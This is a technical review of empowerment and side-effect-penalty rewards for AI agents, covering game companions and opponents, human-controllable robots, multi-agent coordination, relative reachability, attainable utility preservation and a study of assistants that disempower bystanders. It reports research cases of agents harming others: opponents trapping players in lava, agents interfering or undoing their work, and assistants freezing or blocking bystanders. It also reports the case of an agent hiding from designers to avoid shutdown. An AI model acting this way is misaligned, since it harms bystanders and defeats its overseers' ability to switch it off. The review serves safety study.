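In the last scenario, one enemy threatened the player and another threatened the companion. When the player could survive a hit, the companion escaped its own attacker, killed the player's, and then dealt with its own. When the next hit would kill the player, the companion sacrificed itself to save the player.

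### Reversing the sign

*New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius, 2018) uses the same formula to control an opponent. The main change is a negative weight on the player's empowerment. The transfer term keeps its positive sign, because an opponent also has to stay where it can affect the player.

| Character | Own | Player's | Transfer | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
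| Companion | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Shoots attackers, follows the player and keeps out of the way |
| "Opportunist" opponent | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 | Stays in its own half and shoots a player who comes in |
| "Daredevil" opponent | 0 to 0.1 | −1.0 | 0.1 | Chases the player and shoots |

The researchers then changed the game but kept the same formula. On a platform surrounded by lava, an opponent that could only walk stood in the player's way. When the opponent could also push, it shoved the player into the lava and blocked every way back. In a level with remote-controlled guns, the opponent stood on the triggers and fired whichever gun the player was passing.

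When the opponent could also heal the player, it still pushed the player into the lava, but it healed them just enough to keep them alive when they were close to death. The player remained too weak to climb back onto the platform. Killing the player would have reduced the player's empowerment to zero, but the opponent would have lost the control it had from being able to push and heal the player. When the researchers lowered the weight on the opponent's own empowerment, it let the player die.

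Both studies describe behaviour in a few scenarios built for the purpose. *A quantitative study of interactions between coupled empowerment maximising and general game playing agents*, a master's thesis at Aalto University, reports a much larger test. It recorded 39,240 runs on 120 maps, with a planning program as the player and three settings of the weights for the other character. The setting meant to be hostile lowered the player's score compared with a character that acted at random, but supportive behaviour did not emerge. This is stronger evidence against the companion than the earlier scenarios are for it, at least when the player is a competent program. One possible reason that hostile behaviour emerged and supportive behaviour did not is that losing almost any option can hurt a player, while an extra option helps only if the player has a use for it.

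### Giving the human control over the robot

The companion and the opponent both gain from being able to affect the player. For a robot that works with people, Salge and Polani propose using transfer empowerment in the opposite direction, from the human's actions to the robot's sensors. They combine it with the robot's own empowerment and the human's as rough stand-ins for Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The robot's own empowerment gives it a reason to preserve itself, the human's gives it a reason to protect the human, and the transfer term gives it a reason to stay responsive to the human.

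One of their two reasons for preferring this direction is that control over a shared variable is limited, as with the lamp. The more the robot controls the human's situation, the less control the human has, so a robot rewarded for its influence has an incentive to take control away from the human.

The other reason is that people, in Salge and Polani's view, should not have to become more predictable for a robot. One agent can influence another directly through the environment, as when a person pushes a robot, or through the other agent's reactions, as when a robot sees a person point and drives that way. A robot can change its own behaviour to make its reactions to a human more reliable, but making a human's reactions to a robot more reliable would require the human to change.

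Small two-dimensional simulations illustrate the terms by mapping how each value depends on the robot's position. In one, a laser blocks the human but not the robot. The human's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and shields the human. This advantage appears only when the human is close enough to the beam to pass it within the planning horizon, so the robot has no reason to help earlier.

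Another simulation includes a safety mechanism that turns the robot off when the human comes within a set distance. The robot's own empowerment falls near that distance and is zero inside it. Transfer empowerment from the human is higher in a ring around the human at that distance, because there the human can stop the robot or let it continue by choosing where to step. A robot that maximised only its own empowerment would keep away from the human, while the transfer term rewards it for staying close enough for the human to stop it.

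How far the robot stays from the person depends on how well it can predict where they are going. With a more accurate model, the robot's empowerment was higher in safe places near the person. People who are hard to predict add noise, so a robot that tries to keep its own empowerment high avoids them.

In a third simulation, the robot copied the human's movements whenever it could see the human. Transfer empowerment was high wherever the robot had a clear view of the human and was not so close that it shut down. Salge and Polani suggest that a person could learn such regular reactions and use their own movements as commands.

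The measure requires the reactions to be regular, but not to be what the person wants. If a robot comes when someone beckons and leaves when they wave it off, each with probability 0.9, the person has 0.53 bits of control over it. A robot that leaves when beckoned and comes when waved off, equally reliably, gives them the same 0.53 bits. A person could learn to use either robot, but the second would be dangerous for a stranger who needed it to move away quickly.

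Salge and Polani do not specify how to weight the three terms. They argue that a strict order of priority would not work because there is nearly always some tiny gain in the human's empowerment to pursue, so the other two terms would never matter. They conjecture that maximising the human's empowerment over a long enough horizon would produce the other two behaviours anyway, since a broken or unresponsive robot would be no use later. They do not test this in simulation. The calculation fixes each sequence of actions in advance, so it cannot fully represent two agents that keep reacting to each other. Salge and Polani say they have not yet treated true multi-agent empowerment.

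### Teammates that react to each other

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) also studies how agents react to each other. Agents that train together can learn to rely on what their partners usually do instead of watching what they are doing now, and they fail when a partner changes. The researchers add one of two empowerment terms, with a weight of 1, to the team's task reward.

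Their transfer empowerment ends in the partner's next action rather than in its sensors:

𝔈_T(s) = max over ω of I(a_k at t ; a_j at t+1 | s).

Here ω is a hypothetical policy for agent k, used only to find the maximum. Agent k can influence j's action only through j's own decision, so the value is high only if j would respond differently to different actions by k. The reward trains j, the agent that responds, whereas the social influence reward usually goes to the agent that causes the response.

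Suppose k can send two symbols, and j goes left after one and right after the other with probability 0.9. If k always sends the first symbol, it earns no social influence reward, but transfer empowerment is still 0.53 bits, since j would react if the symbol changed. An agent rewarded for transfer empowerment can therefore keep repeating the best action without losing that reward.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the size of the team. If every agent is to react to every other, 3 agents have 6 such pairs and 10 agents have 90. The second term avoids this by using the joint empowerment of the whole team:

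𝔈_J(s) = max over ω of I(a at t ; s at t+1 | s at t),

where a is the combined action of all the agents and ω is now a hypothetical policy for the team. Neural networks estimate both terms through a lower bound like Mohamed and Rezende's.

The first test had a speaker that could not move and a listener that could. The listener had to reach one of several landmarks, and only the speaker knew which. The easy version had three landmarks and three symbols. The hard version had six landmarks, only five symbols, and six obstacles that the listener could not see. The baselines were DDPG, which trains each agent separately; MADDPG, which uses all the agents' observations during training; and the social influence reward.

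| Training method | Easy: target reached | Hard: target reached | Hard: obstacle hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 32.0% | 30.1% | 60.8% |
| MADDPG | 92.0% | 40.5% | 49.4% |
| Social influence | 88.0% | 31.5% | 51.2% |
| Transfer empowerment | 91.1% | 61.1% | 31.1% |

Transfer empowerment did no better than MADDPG in the easy version. It helped in the hard version, where the speaker could no longer name each landmark with a single symbol and the listener had to keep following the speaker's directions.

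In the second test, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks without colliding.

| Training method | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| MADDPG | 53.3% | 80.5% |
| Social influence | 70.3% | 61.9% |
| Transfer empowerment | 43.3% | 89.9% |
| Joint empowerment | 13.3% | 95.9% |

In simulations with three cars, joint empowerment also cut the collision rate compared with MADDPG, from 12.7% to 5.6% on roads with junctions and from 31.9% to 12.4% on roads with obstacles.

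Van der Heiden and colleagues argue that both terms favour agents that react to each other. This holds for transfer empowerment, which is zero if the partner ignores everything. It is less clear for joint empowerment, because the formula replaces the agents' real policies with the hypothetical ω, so the value of a state doesn't depend on whether the agents would actually react. Joint empowerment is low where agents are too close together to manoeuvre, so it rewards them for keeping their distance, which alone could explain the drop in collisions.

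All these agents also worked with the partners they had trained with. The method was meant to help agents cope with a changed partner, but the researchers leave unfamiliar partners, including people, to future work. The result tables have no error margins, and every method used training settings from an earlier MADDPG study, which may have disadvantaged the social influence reward.

### Treating the others as interference

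With more agents, the calculation becomes circular. Ann's empowerment depends on how Ben might act, but the range of actions that maximizes Ben's empowerment depends on how Ann might act. Shah and colleagues solve this with the interference channel, a telecommunications model in which several pairs of senders and receivers share the same airwaves. Each agent's actions are the signal it sends, its own later state is the signal it receives, and the other agents' signals interfere with what it receives.

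They approximate the channel by working out how small pushes would change the future. If an agent's sensor registers a single number, its empowerment in bits is approximately

𝔈 = ½ log₂ [1 + signal / (noise + interference)].

The signal is how widely the agent's own pushes could spread its later state, and the interference is how widely other agents' pushes could spread that state. With a signal of 3 and noise of 1, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. Interference of 2 from a neighbour reduces this to half a bit.

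An agent that can affect several things at once must also decide how to divide its limited strength among them. The solution is called water-filling, because it treats the agent's strength as water poured into a tank with an uneven floor. Each section of the floor stands for one thing the agent can affect, and is higher where the noise is larger relative to the agent's effect. The water fills the lowest sections first. If the floor has two sections, at heights 1 and 3, then pouring in 4 units of water brings the surface to height 4, so the agent puts 3 units of strength into the first and 1 into the second. Its empowerment is then 1.21 bits.

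Suppose a neighbour now interferes with the first section and raises its floor from 1 to 5. If the agent kept to its old plan, it would have 0.55 bits. By pouring the water again, it spends 1 unit on the first section and 3 on the second, and gets 0.63 bits. But this changes how the agent interferes with its neighbour. The full method therefore goes round the group:

1. Simulate what happens over the planning horizon if nobody acts, and calculate how a small push by each agent would change every agent's final state.
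2. For one agent, add up the sensor noise and the interference from everyone else's current plan.
3. Pour that agent's strength again by water-filling.
4. Do the same for the next agent, and keep going round until the plans stop changing.

The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could raise its own empowerment by changing only its own plan. These plans serve only to measure empowerment. An "egoistic" agent chooses the real action that it expects to most increase its own empowerment at the next moment, and an "altruistic" agent chooses the one that it expects to most increase a chosen partner's. Both assume that the others will do nothing in the meantime.

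The agents in this study have no task reward and no learned policy. They know the physics of their world and plan by empowerment alone, so the experiments cannot show how empowerment would interact with a task. The experiments also make little use of the iterative part of the method. Each agent's sensor registers only one angle, which corresponds to a tank with a single section, so the agent's best plan is the same whatever the others do, although their interference still lowers its empowerment.

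### Linked pendulums and flocks

The first experiment connects the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon. Each agent can twist only its own pendulum's hinge and senses that pendulum's angle. An upright pendulum has high empowerment because gravity magnifies a small push, whereas a hanging one swings back.

When both agents were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger one usually swung itself upright and held the weaker one down through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could end up upright, each with high empowerment, though generally less than a dominant agent had when it stood alone. An agent did not stand up if its maximum torque was below about 0.5. The domination came only from the difference in strength and the tendon between them, since neither agent aimed to hold the other down.

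Shah and colleagues then made the right-hand agent altruistic. The left-hand agent now got upright over a much wider range of strengths than it could with an egoistic partner. The altruist lifted it using the same tendon that had let a strong agent hold its partner down. The stronger the altruist, the weaker the left-hand agent could be and still get upright.

The second experiment used a flock of 125 simulated agents moving at constant speed. Under the usual rules for such flocks, each agent turns towards the average direction of its neighbours, and soon they all travel the same way. Their average empowerment falls as they line up. Shah and colleagues let each agent also control its own turning, and its sensor registers only its direction of travel.

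With egoistic agents, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. Agents far apart had almost no effect on each other, so this pattern arose from many local interactions.

In an altruistic version with 100 agents, the leader maximised its own empowerment, while the other 99 maximised the leader's. The 99 aligned with one another, and the leader travelled against them. Moving against the flock probably increases the leader's empowerment for the same reason that standing upright increases a pendulum's. The leader's neighbours are pulling it round, so a small push either way makes a large difference to its final direction.

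The other agents raised the leader's empowerment by giving up their own freedom of direction. Their objective included only the leader's empowerment, so it did not account for this loss. Adding the other agents' empowerment to the objective would at least account for it.

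## Penalising the loss of others' options

Rewarding the acting agent for everyone's options would make it take account of losses like those in the flock. A more modest remedy is to penalise it only when it leaves others with fewer options than they would otherwise have had. This requires a reference policy, such as doing nothing, so that the designer can compare others' options with those they would have had if the agent had followed that policy.

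Let f(s) measure another agent's options in state s, and let s′ be the state that the reference policy would have led to. A reward for expanding options adds λ · f(s) to the acting agent's reward, while a penalty for reducing them subtracts λ · max(0, f(s′) − f(s)). Suppose f counts the rooms a person can enter, and that number would have been four under the reference policy. Locking one of them lowers the acting agent's reward by λ under either rule. Unlocking a fifth raises it by λ under the first rule and doesn't change it under the second.

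### Penalties for an agent's own lost options

Most penalties of this kind come from research on side effects, the damage an agent does because its task reward leaves something out. A robot that earns reward for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk round a vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start by defining how easily the acting agent can get from state x to state y:

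R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the journey takes. The value is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if there is no route. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states y:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(0, R(s′; y) − R(s; y)).

The comparison runs state by state, so a gain cannot make up for a loss. If an action cuts the agent off from 20 of 100 states and opens up 30 others, the penalty is still 0.2 (taking γ = 1). The penalty is an average over states, so it also grows with the damage. A simpler rule that penalises the agent when it cannot return to its starting state gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

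Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the list of states with a list of reward functions. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent the reward

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅),

where Qᵢ is the most the agent could earn under the i-th reward function after its next action, and ∅ means doing nothing. The list does not have to include anything sensible. In one grid, five randomly generated reward functions were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could get it out. The method is still in development: *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust λ while the agent runs, so as to limit how often bad outcomes occur in the long run.

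AUP penalises an agent for gaining options as well as for losing them. Turner and colleagues had in mind an agent whose designers are about to switch it off. If it hides from them, it can earn more under every reward function than it could when switched off, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage hiding. The same rule would work badly for other people's options, because it would penalise a robot for unlocking a trapped person's door.

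Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive a similar term from the idea that the agent may get another task later in the same environment. The auxiliary reward is

β · D(s) · Σ F(i) Vᵢ(s), with Vᵢ(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)],

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach goal i, Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps to that goal, and D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. If the world is deterministic, a reference policy enters the formula by replacing Vᵢ(s) with the smaller of Vᵢ(s) and Vᵢ(s′). The agent then gets no credit for keeping a task possible that would have become impossible anyway.

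All three methods measure what the acting agent itself could still do, so they protect someone else's vase only because the agent might need it later.

In the same papers, an agent whose reference is the starting state has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. In a grid that represents a sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person, who eats it. Nobody can bring the dish back once it is eaten, so an agent that preserves the starting state takes the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. In the 2020 paper, an agent with the future-task reward and no reference policy interfered once per episode, and one with a do-nothing reference never did. When a neural network estimated the reward, the rates were 0.64 and 0.05.

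Comparing with a world in which the agent has done nothing since the start can also lead the agent to undo what it was rewarded for, which the 2018 paper calls offsetting. Suppose an agent is rewarded for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the do-nothing world the vase is broken, so the agent may collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to reduce the difference. The paper avoids this by comparing, at each step, with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, which is also AUP's reference. Each action is then penalised once. To count delayed effects, the agent has to simulate what follows both from taking the action and from skipping it.

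Two years later, Krakovna and colleagues recommended going back to comparing against inaction from the start. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go to the shops, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The step-by-step comparison penalises the agent for opening the door, because doing so would lead to the vase breaking. Once the door is open, however, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

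### Counting what other agents could do

An agent that considers only its own abilities protects others to the extent that they resemble it. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) explicitly assumes this resemblance. Its agent estimates another agent's reward as the reward it would receive in the other's place, which works when both want at least some of the same things. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption for planning programs, which know the rules of their world in advance. It defines negative side effects by how they affect other agents' ability to act.

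*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) presents the corresponding method for reinforcement learning. In its example, students share a kitchen. The acting agent cooks first and leaves, then the others come in and follow their own fixed policies. The acting agent has a set of value functions V and a probability P(V) for each. Each value function gives the total reward that somebody could expect to collect from a given state onwards. It can stand for a particular person, or for one guess about what a person wants.

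At every step before the last, the acting agent earns α₁ times its task reward. The step that takes it to a final state s′ earns

α₁ · r_task + γ · α₂ · F(s′).

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients", and α₂/α₁ has the same role as λ. They propose three versions of F:

- the expected return, Σ P(V) · V(s′)
- the worst case, min V(s′)
- a penalty for making things worse, Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state

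The difference appears when people's interests conflict. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally likely to be the next to need a key, and each loses 1 point per step on the way to it.

| Where the acting agent leaves the key | Ann | Ben | Expected return | Worst case | Penalty version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near Ann | −2 | −10 | −6 | −10 | −9 |
| Halfway | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7.5 |
| Where it was | −8 | −6 | −7 | −8 | −7 |

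If we ignore the acting agent's own effort, the expected return is highest with the key near Ann, the worst case is best with the key halfway, and the penalty version scores highest when the key is left alone. The scores in the last column include all of Ben's losses but none of Ann's gains.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found the same pattern with six agents who took turns playing with a doll. Under the expected return, the first agent left the doll close to most of the others. Under the worst case, it left the doll where the longest walk any other agent would need to reach it was as short as possible. With the penalty, it put the doll back where it had found it, because any other place would have been worse for agent 6. An agent that considered only its own future left the doll by its own door, and an agent given only the task reward took the doll away with it.

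The penalty lets an acting agent offset a loss to someone with a gain to the same person. The agent could break somebody's kettle and leave them a cooked meal, and the formula would record no harm as long as the person's total expected return did not fall.

### Kitchens, keys and gardens

The main experiment compared three agents in the kitchen: one with only its task reward, one that also counted future tasks it might have to do itself, and one that counted the next cook's expected return. The second used a simplified form of the future-task method, without a reference policy. Each entry gives the extra steps for the acting agent, then for the next cook.

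| Scenario | Task reward only | Own future tasks | Next cook's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, cannot finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, cannot finish | 1, cannot finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, cannot finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In Salad, the remaining food spoils unless the acting agent closes the fridge, and both agents with an auxiliary reward closed it. In Peanut, the next cook has an allergy but the acting agent doesn't. Wiping the kitchen takes one step and is enough for the acting agent, while disinfecting it takes two. Only the agent that counted the next cook's return disinfected. In Salt, the acting agent is tall, so when it expected to be the next cook itself, it put the salt on a shelf that the shorter cook took longer to reach. In Cookies, the acting agent turned on an oven it had no use for, which goes beyond preserving options.

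Another experiment, in the preprint of *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), shows how the weight α₂ works in a grid called Craft-World, where two agents each need the only key to a workshop. Both agents act at the same time, and the second follows a fixed policy. The first agent receives its task reward plus α₂ times the second agent's reward.

| Weight α₂ | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
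|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and spares the second a loss of 90, so any weight above 1/90 on the second agent's points makes returning it worthwhile. The first agent loses 8 points by letting the second go first and spares it a loss of 8, which is worthwhile only if the second agent's points count for more than the first's own. In a version where the agents took turns, high weights lowered the average reward, because the first agent carried materials to the workshop when the second could have fetched them with about the same effort or less.

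The weights can also differ from person to person, and then protecting one person can harm another. In one grid, the shortest path to the exit crosses agent 2's garden, and agent 2 loses 20 points whenever someone walks through. With a weight of 0 on agent 2, the acting agent crossed the garden, and with a weight of 1 it went around. With a weight of 10, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced agent 3 to take the long way too. The fence was worth building at a weight of 10 because agent 3's walk through the garden then counted as a loss of 200 points, compared with 20 at a weight of 1.

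All these rewards require information about what other people want. Another version needs less. It uses "options" in a technical sense, where an option is a skill together with the set of states in which an agent can start using it. If P(I) is the probability that somebody will next want to use the skill with starting set I, the acting agent's final reward includes

γ · α₂ · Σ P(I) · [1 if s′ is in I, otherwise 0].

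With equal probabilities, this is proportional to the number of skills that people can still use. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested it with a mail room key that the acting agent could leave in any of three places. Of the five people who might need the key, two could enter Room 1, four could enter Room 2, and all five could enter the common area. The acting agent chose Room 1 when α₂ was 1, Room 2 when it was 5, and the distant common area when it was 25. Leaving the key in Room 2 instead of Room 1 makes it available to another 40% of people, so the acting agent will walk up to 0.4 · α₂ extra steps to get there, which is 0.4 steps when α₂ is 1 and 2 steps when it is 5.

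The experiments show that the formulas work when the acting agent has the right information. In most experiments, that agent knew the next agent's value function exactly, and every grid was deterministic. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that wrong value functions could lead to harm, and that a person whose rewards have a larger scale would count for more. Because the auxiliary reward arrives only at the end, an agent that expects it to be low might put off finishing. They prove that the best policy still finishes if every step carries a penalty, later rewards are not discounted, and finishing is always possible.

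People can use an option only if they know they still have it. If the acting agent hangs the key on a new hook, the next cook may never find it. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) extend the method to some such effects on what others know or believe, and describe the general problem as unsolved.

### One blocked doorway, several verdicts

In the earlier example, a person in a room with a single exit has 1 bit of empowerment when the exit is clear, none when it is blocked, and 0.32 bits when a robot blocks it at random half the time. Suppose the exit is now blocked for one of three reasons: the robot drove into the doorway and stayed there, the owner switched the robot on in the doorway and it has not moved since, or a porter left an immovable crate there while the robot stood idle elsewhere. The table gives the person's current loss in bits, as the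 reference policy defines it.

| Reference | Robot drove in | Robot was switched on there | Porter left a crate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot does nothing from the start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot skips only its latest action | 0 (1 on arrival) | 0 | 0 |
| Robot acts at random | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0 |

The person is equally stuck in every case. Using the starting state as the reference penalises an idle robot for the porter's crate, which gives the robot a reason to get in the porter's way. Using inaction from the start assigns penalties more sensibly, but gives the second robot no reason to move aside. The step-by-step reference penalises the first robot once, when it arrives, and then gives it no reason to leave.

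Measured against random behaviour, both blocking robots are to blame for 0.32 bits, including the one that has never moved. This standard may be reasonable, but it requires a robot to help, since a robot that does nothing fails it. The robot that drove in is also blamed for only a third of the full loss, because a robot moving at random would have been in the way half the time.

### An assistant's effect on a bystander

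AvE and the other empowerment rewards for assistants count one person's options but not a bystander's. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) studied the consequences in *When Empowerment Disempowers*. The 2026 revision, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, adds Claire Jie Zhang as a fourth author and defines the bystander's loss as follows.

Let E_B(s; π_A) be the bystander's effective empowerment over the next H steps, starting from state s, when the assistant follows policy π_A. Add this up along the states the assistant's behaviour leads to:

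J_B(π_A) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ E_B(sₜ; π_A) ].

The disempowerment caused by a learned policy π_A, compared with a reference policy π_ref, is

D_B = J_B(π_ref) − J_B(π_A).

The assistant disempowers the bystander if D_B is above zero.

A theorem then gives conditions under which this happens. An action is a tradeoff if, compared with the reference, it increases the user's present and future empowerment and reduces the bystander's. The bystander ends up disempowered if the learned assistant makes enough tradeoffs that the bystander's losses from them exceed its gains from the rest of the assistant's behaviour. For example, if each tradeoff reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits and the assistant makes 10 more of them than the reference would, the bystander loses at least 2 bits. If it gains at most 1.5 bits elsewhere, it is at least 0.5 bits worse off. The proof does little more than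 add up the bystander's gains and losses, and it doesn't use the user's gain. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained assistants behave this way.

Yang and colleagues built a set of grids called Disempower-Grid. They generated 400 random layouts on a 5×5 grid with walls and movable boxes, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. The user and the bystander are programs that plan the shortest path to a goal, and each gets a new random goal after reaching the last one. The assistant trains on either the user's empowerment, with a horizon of H = 3 steps, or a goal-inference reward for helping the user towards its apparent goal. The reference policy chooses actions uniformly at random. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander. Standard errors are about 5 percentage points, except for the 96% figure, which has a standard error of 2.

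| Assistant | Maximises user's empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Has a body, can push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Has a body, can push and pull | 56% | 61% |
| No body, can move any box | 31% | 58% |
| No body, can also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made no significant difference for assistants with a body, but it made a large difference on the same layouts for those without one, so the loss depends on what the assistant learns as well as on the layout. Greater ability did not always make things worse. With the empowerment objective, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box, perhaps because it then had more ways to help the user without getting in anyone's way.

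Yang and colleagues looked at the layouts with the greatest losses and found a different mechanism for each kind of assistant:

- The assistant that could only push moved boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal itself for the rest of the episode. It did this only when maximising empowerment.
- The one that could also pull arranged the boxes into a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way. This did not happen in every training run.
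- Where the bystander started out trapped in a corner, the assistant that could move any box left it there. The user's goal never appeared in that corner, so freeing the bystander would not have helped the user.
- The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

Whether the trapped bystander counts as disempowered depends on the reference. It counts as disempowered here because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have let it out. If the reference were inaction, there would be no loss, because the assistant did nothing to the bystander.

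Freezing accounts for the biggest difference between the two objectives. Yang and colleagues suggest that a goal-inference assistant freezes the bystander because it treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's progress. The empowerment assistant computes the user's empowerment by simulating a bystander that moves at random, so they suggest that its estimate already accounts for such movements and gives it less reason to suppress them. But this is hard to reconcile with the example of the lamp that Ann and Ben share, where Ben's random button presses take away Ann's control. A randomly moving bystander should lower the user's empowerment, so freezing the bystander should raise it. Training the assistant with an estimate that simulates the bystander's real policy would test the explanation.

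The random reference may also have affected this comparison. If it picks each of the assistant's actions with equal probability, it sometimes freezes the bystander too, which makes an assistant that rarely does so look good. This also makes the 96% more striking, because that assistant left the bystander worse off than one that froze it at random.

### How to read the rates

Under the definition, any fall in the bystander's empowerment is disempowerment, however small. If the rates were calculated this way, an assistant that helped and hurt the bystander equally often would disempower it in about half of the layouts. The rates for the assistants that could only push were close to that, at 43% and 49%. With the assistants whose rates were 27% and 31%, the bystander did at least as well as under the random assistant in most layouts. The results therefore show that assistants can disempower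 bystanders, and that an assistant that infers goals and can freeze people nearly always does. They give less support to the view that assistants generally leave bystanders worse off.

The layouts and the empowerment estimate probably affect the rates as well. Each layout starts with the user trapped by boxes and the other boxes off the bystander's path, so the bystander often has more to lose than to gain when boxes move. The definition of empowerment uses the assistant's learned policy, but the estimate tries each of the bystander's possible first moves equally often and then simulates everyone, including the assistant, moving at random. A box in a doorway therefore lowers the estimate much more than an assistant that steps into the doorway every time the bystander approaches, because the simulated assistant doesn't do this.

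Measuring the fall in empowerment can also miss a real loss. Krakovna and colleagues point out that empowerment stays the same if an agent loses access to one state and gains access to another. If an assistant shut a bystander out of the kitchen but let them into a storeroom of the same size, D_B would be about zero. Relative reachability, applied to the bystander's options instead of the assistant's, would count the loss of the kitchen.

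### Adding the bystander to the reward

Yang and colleagues tested one remedy, training the assistant on the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They call this joint empowerment, but van der Heiden and colleagues use the same name for a different measure, which treats a team as a single agent. Yang and colleagues ran the test on 110 new layouts in which an agent had to pick up a key before entering its goal. An assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them.

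Adding the bystander's empowerment to the reward raised that empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect in the other 48%. Across all 106, the bystander collected significantly more task reward and the user significantly less. In one layout the paper describes in detail, both still did better than with a random assistant, so the user lost only part of the benefit of having an assistant.

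Because this remedy is a bonus with no reference policy, it rewarded the assistant for giving the bystander more control than they would have had without the assistant, possibly at the user's expense. Subtracting D_B only when it is positive would burden the user less, but the study did not try it. Either approach requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which becomes harder as more people share the space. Somebody also has to decide how much a bystander should count compared with the user.

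The simulated people also never change how they respond to the assistant. They plan a path to their goal and keep trying when something blocks it, as the bystander did while the assistant stood on the bystander's goal. A real person would ask the assistant to move, complain to its owner or go somewhere else, and some of the measured losses would disappear.

Adaptation could also hide a loss. Suppose a person learns that a robot always blocks a certain door, and so stops trying to use it. Because effective empowerment depends on what the person actually does, theirs over that door is now zero whichever policy the robot follows. D_B would be zero too, although the robot still blocks the door. The estimate in Disempower-Grid avoids this problem by trying every first move, including ones the bystander would no longer make. A system that learned its estimate from records of real people's behaviour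 would still have the problem.

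## Whether more options leave the other agent better off

Losing an option only matters if the option was worth something. Most of the rewards described so far assume that another agent benefits from having more options, whatever it wants. That argument has three premises:

1. Most goals are easier to reach from a state that keeps many other states within reach.
2. The affected agent can use the options it has.
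3. The measure in the auxiliary reward counts options that matter for the affected agent's goals.

### What holds for most goals

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, whose theorems Franzmeyer and colleagues used to support their measure of choice, deals with a single agent and its own options. It defines the agent's power in a state as the reward it could expect if chance picked its reward function R and it then acted optimally:

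POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ].

V*_R is the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect from s onwards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front puts the result on the scale of one step's reward.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state expects 0.5 per step. If it can choose which of two states to settle in, it expects 0.67 per step, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With k states to choose from, the average is k/(k + 1).

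More options therefore help, but with diminishing returns. Going from one state to two raises the expected reward by 0.17, while going from 512 to 1,024 raises it by only 0.001. In a deterministic world, each change adds 1 bit of empowerment, so an empowerment bonus would reward the acting agent equally for either.

The paper's theorem about options requires a symmetry, but not random rewards. Each policy spends a certain amount of discounted time in each state, and the agent's options in s are the different ways it can divide that time when it starts there. The symmetry holds if swapping the names of states in pairs can turn every useful option from another state s′ into an option from s. Making the same swap among the rewards then turns any reward function that favours s′ into one that favours s. So among all the ways of shuffling a reward function's values between states, at least as many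 favour s as favour s′. This is what the paper means by "most" reward functions.

Suppose an assistant can unlock only one of two doors for a person. One leads to a studio and the other to a library and a gym. If the person wants exactly one of these rooms, the second door leads to it in two of the three possible cases, but unlocking that door doesn't help a person who wants to paint in the studio.

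*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the theorem in terms of credences, or degrees of belief, about which reward function the agent has. The theorem compares all the shuffled versions of those beliefs and counts each once. But an assistant has only one set of beliefs about the person, and those beliefs should favour the studio if the person has paint on their hands.

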